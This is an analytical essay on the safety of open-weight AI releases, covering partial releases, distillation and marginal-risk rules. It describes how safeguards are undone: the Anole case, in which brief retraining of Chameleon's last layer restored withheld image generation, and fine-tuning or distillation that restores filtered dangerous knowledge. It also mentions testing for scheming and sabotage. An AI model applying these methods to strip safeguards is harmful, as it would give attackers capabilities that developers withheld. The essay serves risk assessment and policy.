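attacker's cost = the smaller of (cost of undoing the safeguard, cost of getting the capability another way)

Suppose an attacker can undo a model's safeguard for $20,000, and getting the same capability another way would cost $50,000. Using the model then saves the attacker $30,000. Strengthening the safeguard until it costs $50,000 to undo removes that saving, and strengthening it further adds nothing because the attacker can use the alternative. Estimates of the cost of undoing a safeguard also have to account for attackers sharing restored copies.

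Black and colleagues compared a retrained Evo 2 with a specialised tool on one task, and the specialised tool did far better. That is fairly reassuring for that task, but a single general model might help with many tasks for which no specialised tool exists, and neither study tested how well a retrained Evo 2 could design new viruses.

Few developers report anything that would meet these standards. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in no more than a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Outsiders have no practical way to confirm what a developer left out of the training data. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a company trained a model on particular data, but they require far too much computation for large models.

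A developer also has to commit to a filter before training, and may discover only after a long run that it failed and that training might have to start again. Filters must recognise dangerous material in many languages, and in images as well as text, which Casper and colleagues count among the unsolved problems. A company planning an open release could reduce the risk by first training small filtered models and attacking them. If an attack restores the small models' dangerous capabilities with little effort, and the effort needed barely rises with model size, the company can plan to host the large model instead of releasing its weights.

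## Publishing only part of a model: Chameleon, ESM3 and Muse Glimmer

A developer that thinks a model is too risky or too valuable to publish whole can publish part of it. In 2024 Meta released Chameleon, a model that works with text and pictures, without its ability to produce pictures. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models for biology, published the smallest version of its protein model ESM3 and kept the larger ones on its servers. In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model trained on Muse Spark's output, while Muse Spark was still closed. The protection this gives depends on what the published weights still contain. An outside group restored Chameleon's ability to produce pictures with about four chip-hours of training, but the same method could not turn the small ESM3 into the large one.

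### How Anole restored Chameleon's pictures

Chameleon converts each image into a series of tokens, mixes them with text tokens, and learns to predict the next token, whether text or image. A decoder can turn the image tokens the model predicts into a picture.

On 18 June 2024, Meta (2024) released Chameleon models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters under a research-only licence. The models accepted text and images but produced only text. Meta had given them safety training but acknowledged that "risks remain", and it withheld image generation without saying which risks concerned it. It hoped researchers would use the models to design ways to detect and reduce misuse.

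A month later, Chern, Su and colleagues reported in *ANOLE* (2024) that they had restored image generation. They reasoned that Chameleon had learned from both text and images, so the ability should still be in the weights. The model's last layer scores every possible next token. They retrained only the part of that layer that scores image tokens and froze the rest of the 7-billion-parameter model.

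| What the restoration took | Amount |
|---|---|
| Data | 5,859 images from a public art collection |
| Parameters trained | Under 40 million, or less than 0.6% of the model |
| Time | About 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips |

At $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $8. The retrained model, Anole, could draw a Tokyo street at night, a coral reef and dinosaurs walking through Times Square. Chern and colleagues show examples but report no scores, so it is hard to tell how close Anole came to the version Meta kept private. It was good enough for a team that included its developers to use in *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025), for experiments in which a model draws pictures as part of its reasoning.

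The group published its weights, code and data, so nobody else had to repeat this small effort. It warned that it had not trained the image output to be safe. If Meta had released the full model, ordinary users would probably have got image generation with some safety training instead of none. The harm was probably small, because people could already download image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

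### Whether a capability is absent or only disconnected

Meta removed Chameleon's means of expressing an ability that the rest of the network still had. A capability is disconnected if the weights hold most of what it needs and a small change restores it. It is absent if anyone who wants it must supply the missing part, which could be knowledge, computing power or a larger network.

The best sign of a disconnected capability is that a little narrow training restores a broad ability. Chameleon's last layer only translates the network's internal state into scores for tokens. Retraining part of that layer on fewer than 6,000 pictures could hardly have taught the model to draw such varied scenes unless the frozen layers already represented what should come next. Reasoning in Qwen2.5 followed the same pattern. By contrast, retraining Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses helped it much less with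 their distant relatives, which suggests that much of the knowledge was missing.

A developer can also compare two costs:

restoration ratio = cost of restoring the capability / cost of building it afresh

For Chameleon, a rough estimate of the second cost uses the common rule that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If an A100 chip performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training a 7-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, a modest amount, would take about 93,000 chip-hours and cost about $190,000. Restoring image generation took four chip-hours, or about 1/23,000 of that time. The text-only weights Meta released therefore already contained nearly all the expensive work behind image generation, leaving almost none for competitors or potential abusers to do.

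Adding knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data can also take little computing, as *Deep Ignorance* showed, so the ratio should account for how hard the data is to get too. Chern and colleagues used ordinary art, while an attacker who wants to restore weapons knowledge has to find text about weapons.

Meta could have run the Anole experiment itself before the release. If the experiment had succeeded, Meta would have known that the capability was only disconnected, though a failure would have proved less, since another team might know a better method. Deleting the image part of the last layer probably would not have helped, because Chern and colleagues retrained that part. A model that never learned to produce images would have been safer. Chern and colleagues note that many open models can only interpret images, but Meta would probably have needed another expensive training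 run to make one.

### ESM3's larger sizes

ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the largest version has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The company published a version with 1.4 billion parameters and offers its small, medium and large models through an API.

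The small model's files do not contain the large model's extra parameters, so an attacker has nothing to reconnect. Someone who wants to build the large model from scratch has to train it. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, not including data, staff and failed attempts.

Withholding the larger versions of a model protects only against abilities that depend on size. EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 were better at designing proteins in which distant parts of the chain fold into exact positions next to each other. This advantage became clearer after further training on feedback, which suggests that retraining the small model would not close the gap. The company does not report a similar comparison for dangerous tasks, but size probably matters for those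 too. In the experiments on ESM-2, an earlier protein model, larger unfiltered versions predicted the effects of viral mutations better than smaller ones.

A small model can partly make up for its lower ability by producing many answers for a second model to choose from, as in Davidson and colleagues' mathematics example. A customer could also train the small ESM3 on the large one's designs. This is plausible because EvolutionaryScale itself trained ESM3 partly on hundreds of millions of synthetic data points, including predicted protein structures. A host can at least look for customers who collect outputs on that scale.

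For the open version, EvolutionaryScale also removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes a protein's function. These measures are probably much easier to undo than the difference in size, since Maiwald and colleagues reversed a similar data filter on ESM-2 with few resources. The keyword filter may only make a capability harder to reach, because a model without the label for a function can still encode which proteins perform it.

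### Muse Glimmer as a smaller descendant

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained it on data generated by Muse Spark, then ran two more rounds, one for long prompts and reasoning and one for work as an agent. A compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for people who want to keep their data private or cut costs.

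Meta had already published two student models, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 while only previewing Behemoth, their much larger teacher (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026).

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns what the teacher's examples demonstrate, as far as it can. A developer can leave dangerous subjects out of those examples, but the student may still learn them from the rest of its training data, and only testing the student can show whether it has. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, compares Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size and with Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models, giving the scores as percentages.

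| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Muse Spark scored 49.7 on the virology test in April, so Glimmer is clearly weaker there, but on laboratory protocols Glimmer beats both models of its size and comes within two points of Kimi K3. Meta concludes that Glimmer is roughly in line with its size class and unlikely to enable new threats. That is a fair reading of the scores as a whole, although a smaller model does not lose every skill to the same degree.

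Meta also tested Glimmer on the steps most likely to stop a real attacker, and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk. The model card does not mention training Glimmer in a dangerous subject before testing it, so these ratings may understate what an attacker could get from it.

Keeping the parent model closed gave only temporary protection. On 15 October, Meta published Muse Spark Open, and anyone able to run it can now use it as a teacher. DeepSeek's distillation into Qwen2.5-32B, which is about Glimmer's size, probably cost around $11,000 in computing. An attacker could spend a similar amount teaching Glimmer a dangerous subject, then share the resulting model, which would run on a home computer. Muse Spark Open needs far more expensive hardware, so publishing it can make Glimmer more dangerous even in the hands of people who could never run Muse Spark Open themselves.

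### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Companies often have both kinds of reason for withholding part of a model, and they seldom explain how much each one counted.

| What the company withheld | Safety reason given | Commercial reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's image output | Unspecified remaining risks | None |
| ESM3's larger sizes | None in the launch post | None in the launch post |
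| Muse Spark, before October 2026 | Avoiding new levels of risk, according to Axios' sources | Keeping some parts proprietary, according to the same sources |
| Muse Wonder | "Security", as Kitson reports | Possibly "performance", which Kitson also reports |

EvolutionaryScale says it published the small ESM3 because sharing research speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. Its reasons for hosting the larger versions look mainly commercial. It planned specialised models for drug design, and Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* promoted the full family to researchers and large drug companies. The open model was for non-commercial use. The company does not seem to have a fixed size limit for open weights, since its *Cambrian Open License Agreement* also covers those of ESMC 6B, a different model more than four times as large as the open ESM3.

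Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta released Glimmer to regain momentum, compete with Chinese open models and win support from users and government. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the strategy as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware that other companies control. The EU's AI Act gives developers another reason to publish smaller models. It exempts genuinely open models from some documentation duties, but Kitson notes that this exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks.

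Muse Wonder is the hardest case to interpret. Meta launched it on 12 October 2026. The model is available through an API and a coding product, but only the coding product's subscribers can use the stronger Muse Wonder Full (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). On launch day, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Alexandr Wang later gave two reasons, one of which was "performance". This could mean protecting a lead over competitors, but Kitson does not explain it.

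Safety is a plausible reason to keep Wonder closed. According to *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026), Meta could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk for Muse Wonder Full without safeguards. With safeguards, including classifiers that run outside the model, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". Anyone who downloaded the model could run it without those classifiers. But Meta had given Muse Spark the same ratings in April and still published a later version of Spark, so the ratings alone do not explain why one model is open and the other closed.

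If a company withholds a model for safety reasons, it should specify what would change its decision, such as a test result or a new safeguard. Commercial reasons for withholding a model tend to disappear once the company has something better to sell. Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after launching Wonder, which fits the commercial explanation well. But Meta had also given the model extra safety training, so safety may have affected the timing too. Outsiders could distinguish safety motives from commercial ones much more easily if Meta stated what would have to change before it published Wonder.

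### Rules for partial releases

Developers have mostly handled partial releases with rules written for whole models. Meta's April framework covers what it calls "Frontier AI", and Meta decided that Glimmer fell outside the definition because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway "as a matter of prudence". That was sensible, but it means Meta did not consider the assessment compulsory for a model that anyone can download. If Meta always uses its newest flagship for the comparison, a successor to Glimmer could be very capable and still be exempt because the flagship is more capable.

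A framework should instead judge every published model by its own capabilities. Tse and colleagues come close to this rule by asking developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model or its form of release. Not every file needs a full assessment. Meta published Glimmer at full precision and in two compressed versions whose average scores were only 0.2% and 1.0% lower, so one assessment can reasonably cover all three. But a version with a modality removed needs its own test, in which the developer tries to restore that modality.

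Developers also need a rule that a parent model's rating can stand in for a test of its descendant only if the parent has passed the tests for open release. Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark's, on the grounds that Glimmer is broadly weaker. But Meta had assessed Muse Spark as a hosted product whose weights users would not have. A fine-tuned Glimmer might be better at hacking than Muse Spark without fine-tuning, especially since Meta gave Glimmer extra training as an agent. OpenAI had a stronger basis for relying on its larger gpt-oss model when it released the smaller one, because it had adversarially trained the larger one first.

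Limits on distillation would cover the remaining route from a closed model to open weights. Glimmer's model card mentions no limit on what Meta may distil from a closed parent. Meta now plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for users of its Muse products. If Meta publishes the weights of any of these models, some of Wonder's abilities will become public even though Wonder stays closed.

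A workable limit would require the developer to keep dangerous subjects out of the teacher's examples, then check whether the student does better in those subjects than a similar model trained without the teacher. Glimmer's score on laboratory protocols warrants this check because it could come from Muse Spark's examples or from Meta's other training data. Meta could find out which by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they learn from Muse Spark.

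## Comparing a release with what is already available: Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. It did so largely because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects it tested. This judgement about marginal risk is probably right for Inkling. But if every developer reasons this way, the danger from open models can grow a great deal without any single release seeming to matter.

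### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines was betting that businesses would prefer a model they could customise. The company did not present Inkling as the strongest model available, so it asked the fairly narrow safety question of whether publishing the weights would add materially to the risk existing open models already posed.

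Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. The first tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests more generally, including requests to a model with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that both models' results were in line with those of other open models in all three sets.

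Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Only FAR.AI examined the skills that matter most for catastrophic misuse, so the number of testers makes that part of the assessment seem better checked than it was. Thinking Machines also summarises all four sets of findings together, saying the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The finding about safeguards is of little use in judging an open release because users can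 remove them, as the company acknowledges. More usefully, the company also tested helpful-only variants of both models and found no new uplift in weapons or hacking.

Thinking Machines says that finding a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its rivals can still be more dangerous if it is cheaper to run, easier to retrain or able to help people in a new way. The company says it considered all of these. But its reason for concluding that neither model meaningfully broadens access is that people can already download models of similar or greater strength. This is another comparison of capability, and it does not establish whether Inkling is easier to use.

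### What the model cards show

Neither model card gives scores for weapons or hacking. The only safety scores they list alongside those of other open models come from FORTRESS and StrongREJECT, two tests of how a model handles harmful requests. FORTRESS also includes harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much. The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
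|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |

Inkling does well here, and ordinary users who switch to it from DeepSeek V4 Pro would get a model that resists far more harmful requests. But these scores apply only to the released version, with its refusals intact.

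The general benchmarks in the Thinking Machines card for Inkling are better evidence, though indirect. On every capability test where the card includes scores for other open models, at least one of them beats Inkling. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, GLM 5.2 scores 82.7% and Inkling scores 63.8%. If dangerous skills rise with general ability, Inkling is unlikely to lead in them.

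That link may be weak in biology, however, if dangerous knowledge depends on particular training documents, as Thinking Machines suspects. Two models with equal general scores could then differ considerably in how much they would help someone make a biological weapon, and only scores on the dangerous subjects would show whether they do.

Inkling looks most like an advance in audio. Its own card has no audio scores for other open models, but Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) includes scores for one of them, MiMo V2.5. Inkling scores 56.6% on Audio MC, compared with 30.4% for MiMo, and leads by four to five points on two other audio tests. Better handling of speech might matter to someone who needs advice while their hands are busy in a laboratory. A developer could check this by having novices carry out a harmless procedure with spoken help from each model.

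Inkling-Small may widen access, because its compressed version needs 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, less than a third of what Inkling needs, and can run on a single high-end chip. Inkling-Small also scores higher than Inkling on GPQA Diamond (89.5% against 87.2%) and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (80.2% against 77.6%). It leads the next best open model on its card by only 0.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified. None of these differences looks material. But Inkling, published only 15 days earlier, is already among the open models in that comparison, so a developer's own release can quickly become part of the baseline for its next one.

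In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found Inkling's model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". He also noted that the company was still testing Inkling-Small and would hold back its weights until it had finished. It was right to test before release. The conclusion about both models is plausible, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust. Thinking Machines could help them check it by publishing the weapons and hacking scores of its helpful-only variants alongside those of two or three rival open models. If some results are too sensitive to publish, it could report only the differences between the models, without the test questions.

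Ease of customisation needs a separate test, because Thinking Machines sells customisation and designed Inkling for it. Two models that perform equally well before retraining might perform differently afterwards, so the company could retrain Inkling and a rival on the same specialist data with the same budget and compare how much each improves.

### Where the idea comes from

Marginal risk became a standard part of the debate about open models in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should show that an open model helps with a harm more than closed models or existing technology such as web search, not just that it can help. They proposed assessing the risk and defences that exist without open models, then looking for evidence of what open models add and how easily people could defend against it. The US National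 Telecommunications and Information Administration used a similar comparison in its July 2024 report on open-weight models, which recommended that the government monitor such models but not restrict them for the time being.

In its simplest form,

marginal risk = risk if the model is published − risk if it is not

The difficulty is deciding what would be available if the model were not released. The 2024 work mainly compared open models as a group with closed models and older technology. Thinking Machines compared one open model with other open models, which is a much easier test to pass.

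Suppose novices can complete 10% of the hardest steps in a weapons project using books and the web, 40% with the best existing open model, and 43% with a new one. The new model adds 33 percentage points over books and the web, but three over the existing model. Both figures are correct, so a developer could call the model a serious danger or a negligible one depending on which comparison it used.

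### How different rules word the comparison

The Frontier Model Forum divides baselines into fixed ones, which stay the same whatever other companies do, and marginal ones, which change with what is on the market. Its survey of members' frameworks predates Meta's 2026 version, so some of the wording may have changed since. The table adds the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and the decisions on gpt-oss and Inkling.

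| Baseline | Where it appears | Effect when a rival publishes a more dangerous open model |
|---|---|---|
| No general-purpose AI | Meta's "net new" rule since April 2026 | None |
| Tools or risks of a fixed year | OpenAI's "High" level for biology (2021); Anthropic's assessment before safeguards (2023) | None |
| Existing open models | Thinking Machines on Inkling; OpenAI's extra question about gpt-oss | The next release may be as dangerous |
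| All available models and tools | Meta's "net new" rule in 2025; Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks | The next release may be as dangerous |
| A model already judged safe | The EU code | None unless someone judges the rival's model safe |

Meta has moved the furthest toward judging a release against what is already available. In 2025, it limited its framework to "net new" outcomes, which nobody could achieve "with existing tools and resources". The Forum took these resources to include other companies' frontier models. Meta would also rate a model critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

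That definition fails when two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week. An attacker who could not get one would use the other, so neither model uniquely enables the attack and neither counts as critical, even though the attack would have been impossible without at least one of them. Meta's 2026 framework relies mainly on whether a model "substantially contributes" to a scenario. Two models can both do that, so neither company could excuse itself by pointing to the other.

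Meta also now asks whether people could achieve an outcome without general-purpose AI. Its main hacking scenarios compare costs with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", whereas the 2025 version compared them with black-market services. Under the old wording, a criminal service that used AI would have lowered the cost used for comparison.

However, Meta still uses the older comparison in its definition of an uplift study. The control group has "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet. In the example above, such a study would measure three points of uplift and miss the other 30. Adding a control group with no AI would show both figures and take little extra design work, although finding people who can work without AI tools may get harder.

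Comparing an open release with all available models can understate the risk it adds, because some of those models are hosted. Suppose a hosted model can help with a biological attack but its developer blocks nearly all such requests. An open model with the same ability would be no more capable than the hosted one, yet it would give attackers that ability without the blocks. It would also remain available if the host withdrew its model. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore compare its model only with those whose weights people can already download.

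Google's framework, as the Forum describes it, allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This at least takes into account what happened after the earlier models came out, but a lack of known disasters is weak evidence about rare ones. If a model had a 5% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing none in two years.

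### The EU code's comparison with a safe model

The EU code uses comparison mainly to save developers work. Developers that sign it normally publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risk, but the *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they do not have to if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that such a model can be exempt from independent outside evaluation. The developer has to show, partly through comparable benchmark results, that the model is similar to one already shown to comply with the code.

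This is a better starting point than any model already on the market, because a reckless release does not automatically become a reference. It also fits the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), under which developers are generally expected to use state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with simpler ones. METR's example framework has a separate heading for similarly safe models in its risk assessment section.

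The reference model for an open-weight release should be another open-weight model. A hosted model may be safe because of its filters, which an open-weight model with the same benchmark scores would lack. The reference model should also have passed its own full assessment. If model B qualifies because it resembles A, and C because it resembles B, small differences can add up until C is much riskier than A.

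The chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Willison reports that Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, this comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. With the same amount of data, Inkling-Small would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations and fallen below the threshold, despite scoring higher on several tests. A rule that uses training compute to decide which models need a comparison can therefore miss the more accessible of two similar models.

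### How small steps add up

Suppose that a rule allows each release to add up to 5% to the risk from existing open models, and that each one adds 4%. Then

risk after *n* releases = starting risk × 1.04^*n*

After 12 releases the risk has risen by 60%, and after 18 it has doubled, although every developer followed the rule. The Forum calls this "risk creep". If 12 developers each publish one model, none of them may notice, because each sees only the difference between its own model and the previous one.

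Real tests cannot reliably detect a 4% difference in risk. Some of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss had confidence intervals several points wide, so a model could be slightly riskier than its rivals and still count as comparable. Developers who want to publish also have little reason to look for a difference that small.

The baseline can rise suddenly as well as gradually. The Forum warns that an irresponsible developer could raise it for everyone by releasing a risky model. Careful developers could then release equally risky models and truthfully report no added risk.

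Open models may already be at a level where this matters. On Meta's 44 chemical and biological attack tasks, Muse Spark gave possibly enabling answers on 30 and one open model did so on 29. Meta rated Muse Spark as likely "high" risk without safeguards. By the standard Thinking Machines applied to Inkling, a developer could have argued for publishing Muse Spark that same month because a comparable model was already available. The scores do not prove that either model is dangerous, but they show that a model could be no worse than existing open models and still not be safe to publish.

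OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss was better protected against this because OpenAI also checked the model against its fixed "High" level. Thinking Machines has not named a level of danger at which the comparison would no longer be enough, but it says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Ways to stop the drift

The table applies four rules to the same twelve models. In each case, the risk from open models starts at 100, each new model would raise it by another 4%, and everyone obeys the rule.

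| Rule | Releases allowed | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% above the latest open models | 12 | 160 |
| At most 5% above open models on a fixed date | 1 | 104 |
| At most 5% per release and 20% in total since that date | 4 | 117 |
| Never above 140 | 8 | 137 |

**A fixed date** best prevents drift, and open weights make it fairly practical. Companies retire hosted models, but a tester can download an old open model and run it on a new test years later. However, the date is arbitrary and becomes less relevant over time. The rule would still block a 10% more capable model even if better defences had made it harmless. Someone would have to update the baseline occasionally, ideally based on evidence about defences and not just because newer models had come out.

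**A cumulative cap** is a fixed date with a larger allowance, plus a limit on how much of it one release can use. That limit slows the rise and gives defenders time between steps. But developers share the allowance, so each has a reason to publish before its rivals use it up. A cap that each company adopts for its own models avoids this race but does not limit the total, so it achieves very little if twelve companies can each add 20%. This rule seems to need a government or an industry body to track the total.

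**An absolute ceiling** is the easiest for one developer to adopt alone. The developer sets a level of danger and does not publish models above it, whatever its rivals have done. It can express the ceiling as a score after worst-case fine-tuning, with the safety margin that open weights need, and outsiders can check the score without knowing the history of other releases. In the example, the ceiling allows risk to rise to 137, so it limits how far risk rises more than how fast. It is also only as good as the evidence used to set it.

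Meta's 2026 framework has a partial safeguard of this kind in its definition of the models it covers. The definition includes any model likely to match or exceed the capabilities of one that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, substantially contribute to a catastrophe. An equally capable successor must therefore be assessed even if it adds no new capabilities. However, this rule applies only when Meta itself has made such a finding about an earlier model.

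All of these rules become harder to defend when a developer breaks them. Suppose one ignores the ceiling of 140 and publishes a model that raises the risk to 160. Companies that follow the rules must then withhold models that would add no further risk. The Forum worries that fixed standards could put such companies at a disadvantage and prove unsustainable without industry-wide agreement.

Some frameworks therefore include an exception. By the Forum's account, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company has released a similarly capable system without similar safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic had a similar provision and promised to push for regulation if it used the provision.

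These conditions make sense for a hosted model. A developer of open weights can meet the requirement for stronger safeguards only if those safeguards are durable. If they are not, a strict reading of the conditions would let a company relax the safeguards on its hosted product but not publish the weights.

Anthropic's provision also covered a rival that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. For open weights, a framework should count only models that people can already download. Otherwise, two developers could each use the other's expected release as an excuse to publish. Even if a rival does publish as expected, releasing first adds some marginal risk. If the rival would publish in four months, releasing an equally dangerous model now gives attackers four extra months to use it.

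### The case for publishing a model that changes nothing

Refusing a release has drawbacks. Thinking Machines argues that open models let the people who do a job shape the AI they use for it, and let outsiders inspect and revise the assumptions a developer built in. It also fears that expertise in training AI will otherwise be concentrated in a few companies. If a model adds no risk, withholding it loses these benefits and protects nobody. A ban would most affect developers who follow rules, and might leave users with models from less careful companies. Inkling's scores on harmful requests give this last point some support.

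This argument is correct if its premise is true, so the question is how sure of the premise a developer needs to be. Suppose publishing a model would bring a benefit of 10, but would cause an extra harm of 150 if the comparison is wrong. Publishing is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of error is below about 7%. A task-by-task comparison of fine-tuned models, repeated by a second team, might justify that much confidence, but a few benchmark averages usually would not.

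Models with similar totals can also be good at different tasks. On the 16 biological tasks in Meta's tests, Muse Spark reached the possibly enabling level on eight and the open model on nine. If the open model's nine included all of Muse Spark's eight, Muse Spark would add no new tasks. If the two overlapped on only one task, someone using both could get possibly enabling help with all 16. A developer should therefore report which tasks its model can do that no existing open model can, and should also test the models together. In its 2026 framework, Meta says only that it may test a model in combination with others.

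Releasing another open model with an existing dangerous ability can also make the danger last longer. If only one open model has the ability, hosting sites can delete it, and people may gradually stop using it as software and hardware change. Both limits are weak, and they are weaker still when companies maintain a dozen current models with the same ability. It is therefore slightly easier to show that a release adds no danger today than to show that it never will.

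Comparison works best well below the danger level, where it could spare a developer from repeating expensive studies for each modest new model and a mistake would do little harm. Judging by its general scores, Inkling looks like this kind of release, although it is hard to be certain without the weapons and hacking results. Near the danger level, the developer should measure the model's absolute danger, and above it the existence of a similar model should not be enough to permit publication. This will sometimes block a release that would have done no harm. That seems acceptable for weapons capable of mass casualties, because otherwise the least careful developer sets the limit for everyone. Meta's stated approach when it announced Muse Spark Open was roughly this. It called the model the most capable American open-weight model to date, and justified the release by its own thresholds without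 arguing that similar models already existed.
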